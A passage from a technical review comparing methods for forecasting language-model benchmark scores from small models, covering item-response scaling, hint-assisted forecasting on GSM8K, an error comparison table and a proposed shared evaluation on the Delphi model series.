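Nobody appears to have tried clustering on these 46 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of them is generative, meaning that none scores answers the model writes itself. COD leaves out tests that compare the probabilities of listed options, so clustering many of these tasks would first require another way to measure pass rates.

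### Item difficulty without clusters

*Item Response Scaling Laws* keeps the differences between items without sorting them into groups. It adapts a model from human testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the test taker and the difficulty of the question:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta-z)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $z$ is the item's difficulty and $d$ is its discrimination. The method assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The forecaster extends that line to the target, calculates $p$ for every item and averages the results.

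Suppose a small model has an ability of 0, and ability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. Two items have difficulties of 0 and 3, both with $d = 1.5$. The small model has a 50% chance of solving the easy item and a 1% chance of solving the hard one. With 1,000 times more compute, the chances are 99% and 50%. The forecast can include the late rise on the hard item because that item's difficulty is already known.

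Each item has its own curve, but all the curves depend on the same ability. With positive discrimination, no item can become harder as models improve. COD's clusters can differ more freely in their floors, ceilings and rates of growth, but COD has to estimate each cluster's curve from that cluster alone.

The main experiment measured decision accuracy rather than how close the forecasts came to the true scores. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of training-data mixtures for which the forecast correctly picked the mixture with the higher benchmark score at 1 billion parameters. The researchers measured it on the 190 pairs formed by the 20 mixtures they had not used to estimate the item parameters, and they estimated each model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark.

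The method did better than ordinary scaling-law fits on four of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, it only matched an ordinary scaling law fitted to the probability of the correct option. It found no predictive trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which the paper attributes to the similarity of their items. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

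Clustering by difficulty probably wouldn't help much on those three benchmarks either, but they may still be predictable. Krajewski and colleagues forecast HellaSwag to within 3.0 points and WinoGrande to within 1.2, using a single curve and much larger models. The item-response method may have failed on these benchmarks because its models were too small, or because choosing between similar data mixtures requires finer distinctions than forecasting one score.

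The method also requires earlier models' answers to the same questions, so a developer can't use it on a new benchmark until other models have been evaluated on it. The estimated difficulties may not hold under a different evaluation setup.

### Making hard questions easier

COD sets aside items that no small model solves. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead give the small models hints until they can solve some of these items. In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In masking, it includes the whole solution with some words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger teacher model with access to the solution influences the small model's choice of each token.

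The hint level $H$ measures how much help the model gets, with $H = 0$ for the original test. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to all the small models at all hint levels:

$$y = \max\left(F,\; L+\frac{A-L}{1+e^{-(\beta_1x+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is accuracy, $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $F$ is a flat floor, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is the increase in $x$ that helps as much as raising the hint level $H$ by 1. If the ratio is 2, one more hint level helps as much as using 100 times more compute. To forecast the original test, the forecaster sets $H$ to zero and $x$ to the target's value.

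The formula, with logit mixing and Delphi models trained on at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, forecast the $10^{23}$-FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fit to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the hinted forecast had a mean error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6.

Van Adrichem and colleagues achieved this accuracy by averaging three training runs with different random seeds at each compute level below the target. With only one run per level, the mean error rose to 10.2 points. COD could have the same problem, since its series has one model of each size.

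Van Adrichem and colleagues average the forecasts from truncation and masking, neither of which needs a teacher. Across five model families and three benchmarks, the averaged forecast had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary curve. But on Delphi, in extrapolations of more than tenfold, masking alone forecast too low and truncation alone too high, so the average is accurate partly because the errors cancel.

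In the main comparison, the averaged forecast was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 cases. These cases exclude combinations of model family and benchmark in which every model scored above zero without hints, so they are the ones where ordinary curves are fitted to the least informative data. The advantage could be much smaller elsewhere.

Making a test easier with hints is informative only if the hints help more capable models more. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered replacing the model's answer with the correct one in a fixed share of attempts. Two models that both score zero would then improve by the same amount, however different their underlying abilities were.

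Hints might also help COD with its zero-performance items. A forecaster could measure pass rates with hints to estimate which of these items are closest to being solved. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. It would require reliable worked solutions, and logit mixing would also require a suitable teacher with the same tokenizer as the small models.

### Why the errors cannot be ranked

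The forecasts differ in almost everything that affects the size of an error. The table leaves out Lourie and colleagues because they studied trends and did not forecast a particular model's score.

| Forecast | Target | Extrapolation in compute | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COD | 70 billion parameters, $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs | 27-fold | Eight, including GSM8K | Mean error of 1.55 points |
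| Krajewski and colleagues | Several models, up to 17 billion parameters and about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | Up to 6.7-fold | Twelve, including GSM8K | Mean error of 2.03 points |
| *Item Response Scaling Laws* | 1 billion parameters | Varies | Ten multiple-choice tests | Share of data-mixture pairs ranked correctly; varies by benchmark |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, logit mixing | 25 billion parameters, $10^{23}$ FLOPs | 1,000-fold | 256 GSM8K problems | Error under 3 points |
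| Schaeffer and colleagues, compute law | 12 billion parameters, $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | Useful up to about 100-fold | 128 GSM8K problems | About 10% relative error in $-\log(\text{pass rate})$ |

Four of the five forecasts include GSM8K, but comparing their errors on it can mislead, because the same flaw in a curve can cause a large or small error depending on how steep the curve is at the target. COD's error was 2.68 points, about half the single power law's 5.59, even though COD extrapolated further. The target scores differed between forecasts, though. The larger models in the power-law test scored about 58%, judging from their absolute and relative errors, and the largest Delphi model scored 25.9%.

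The choice of error measure has a similar effect. A 10% error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate is a miss of about 3.5 points when the true rate is 50%, but only about 1 point when it is 90%. Decision accuracy can't be converted into points at all, because it measures only whether the forecasts rank the data mixtures correctly. Forecasts that were all exactly 10 points too high would still get a perfect score.

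The methods also used different outside resources. COD used the scores of Qwen2-72B, the item-response method used earlier models' answers, and the hinted forecast used worked solutions and a teacher. A developer with no existing model near the target's ability might prefer the hinted forecast to COD, even if COD had the lower average error in published tests.

A shared test would give every method the same small models, with several training runs at each size, and the same target models. The target models could be trained with 5, 30 and 300 times as much compute as the largest small model. The benchmarks should include some with very mixed items, some with similar items and some that small models can't solve. Each team would register its forecasts and uncertainty ranges before anyone scored the target models. The organisers would report errors in percentage points for every benchmark, and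 separate forecasts that used outside help from those based only on the small models.

To isolate the effect of clustering, researchers should fit the same formula, without an anchor, to each whole benchmark and to its clusters. If single curves fail mainly because benchmarks mix unlike items, the two forecasts should be about equally accurate at 5 times the compute and on benchmarks with similar items. On mixed benchmarks, the advantage of clustering should then grow as the forecasts extend to more compute.

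The organisers could run a smaller version of this test now on Delphi, an open-weight series that covers twelve compute levels between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs, counting the two that van Adrichem and colleagues added. Nearly all the models score close to zero on GSM8K, so the organisers would need easier benchmarks with generated answers. Delphi also has only one model at the highest level, so one unusual training run could determine which method looks best.
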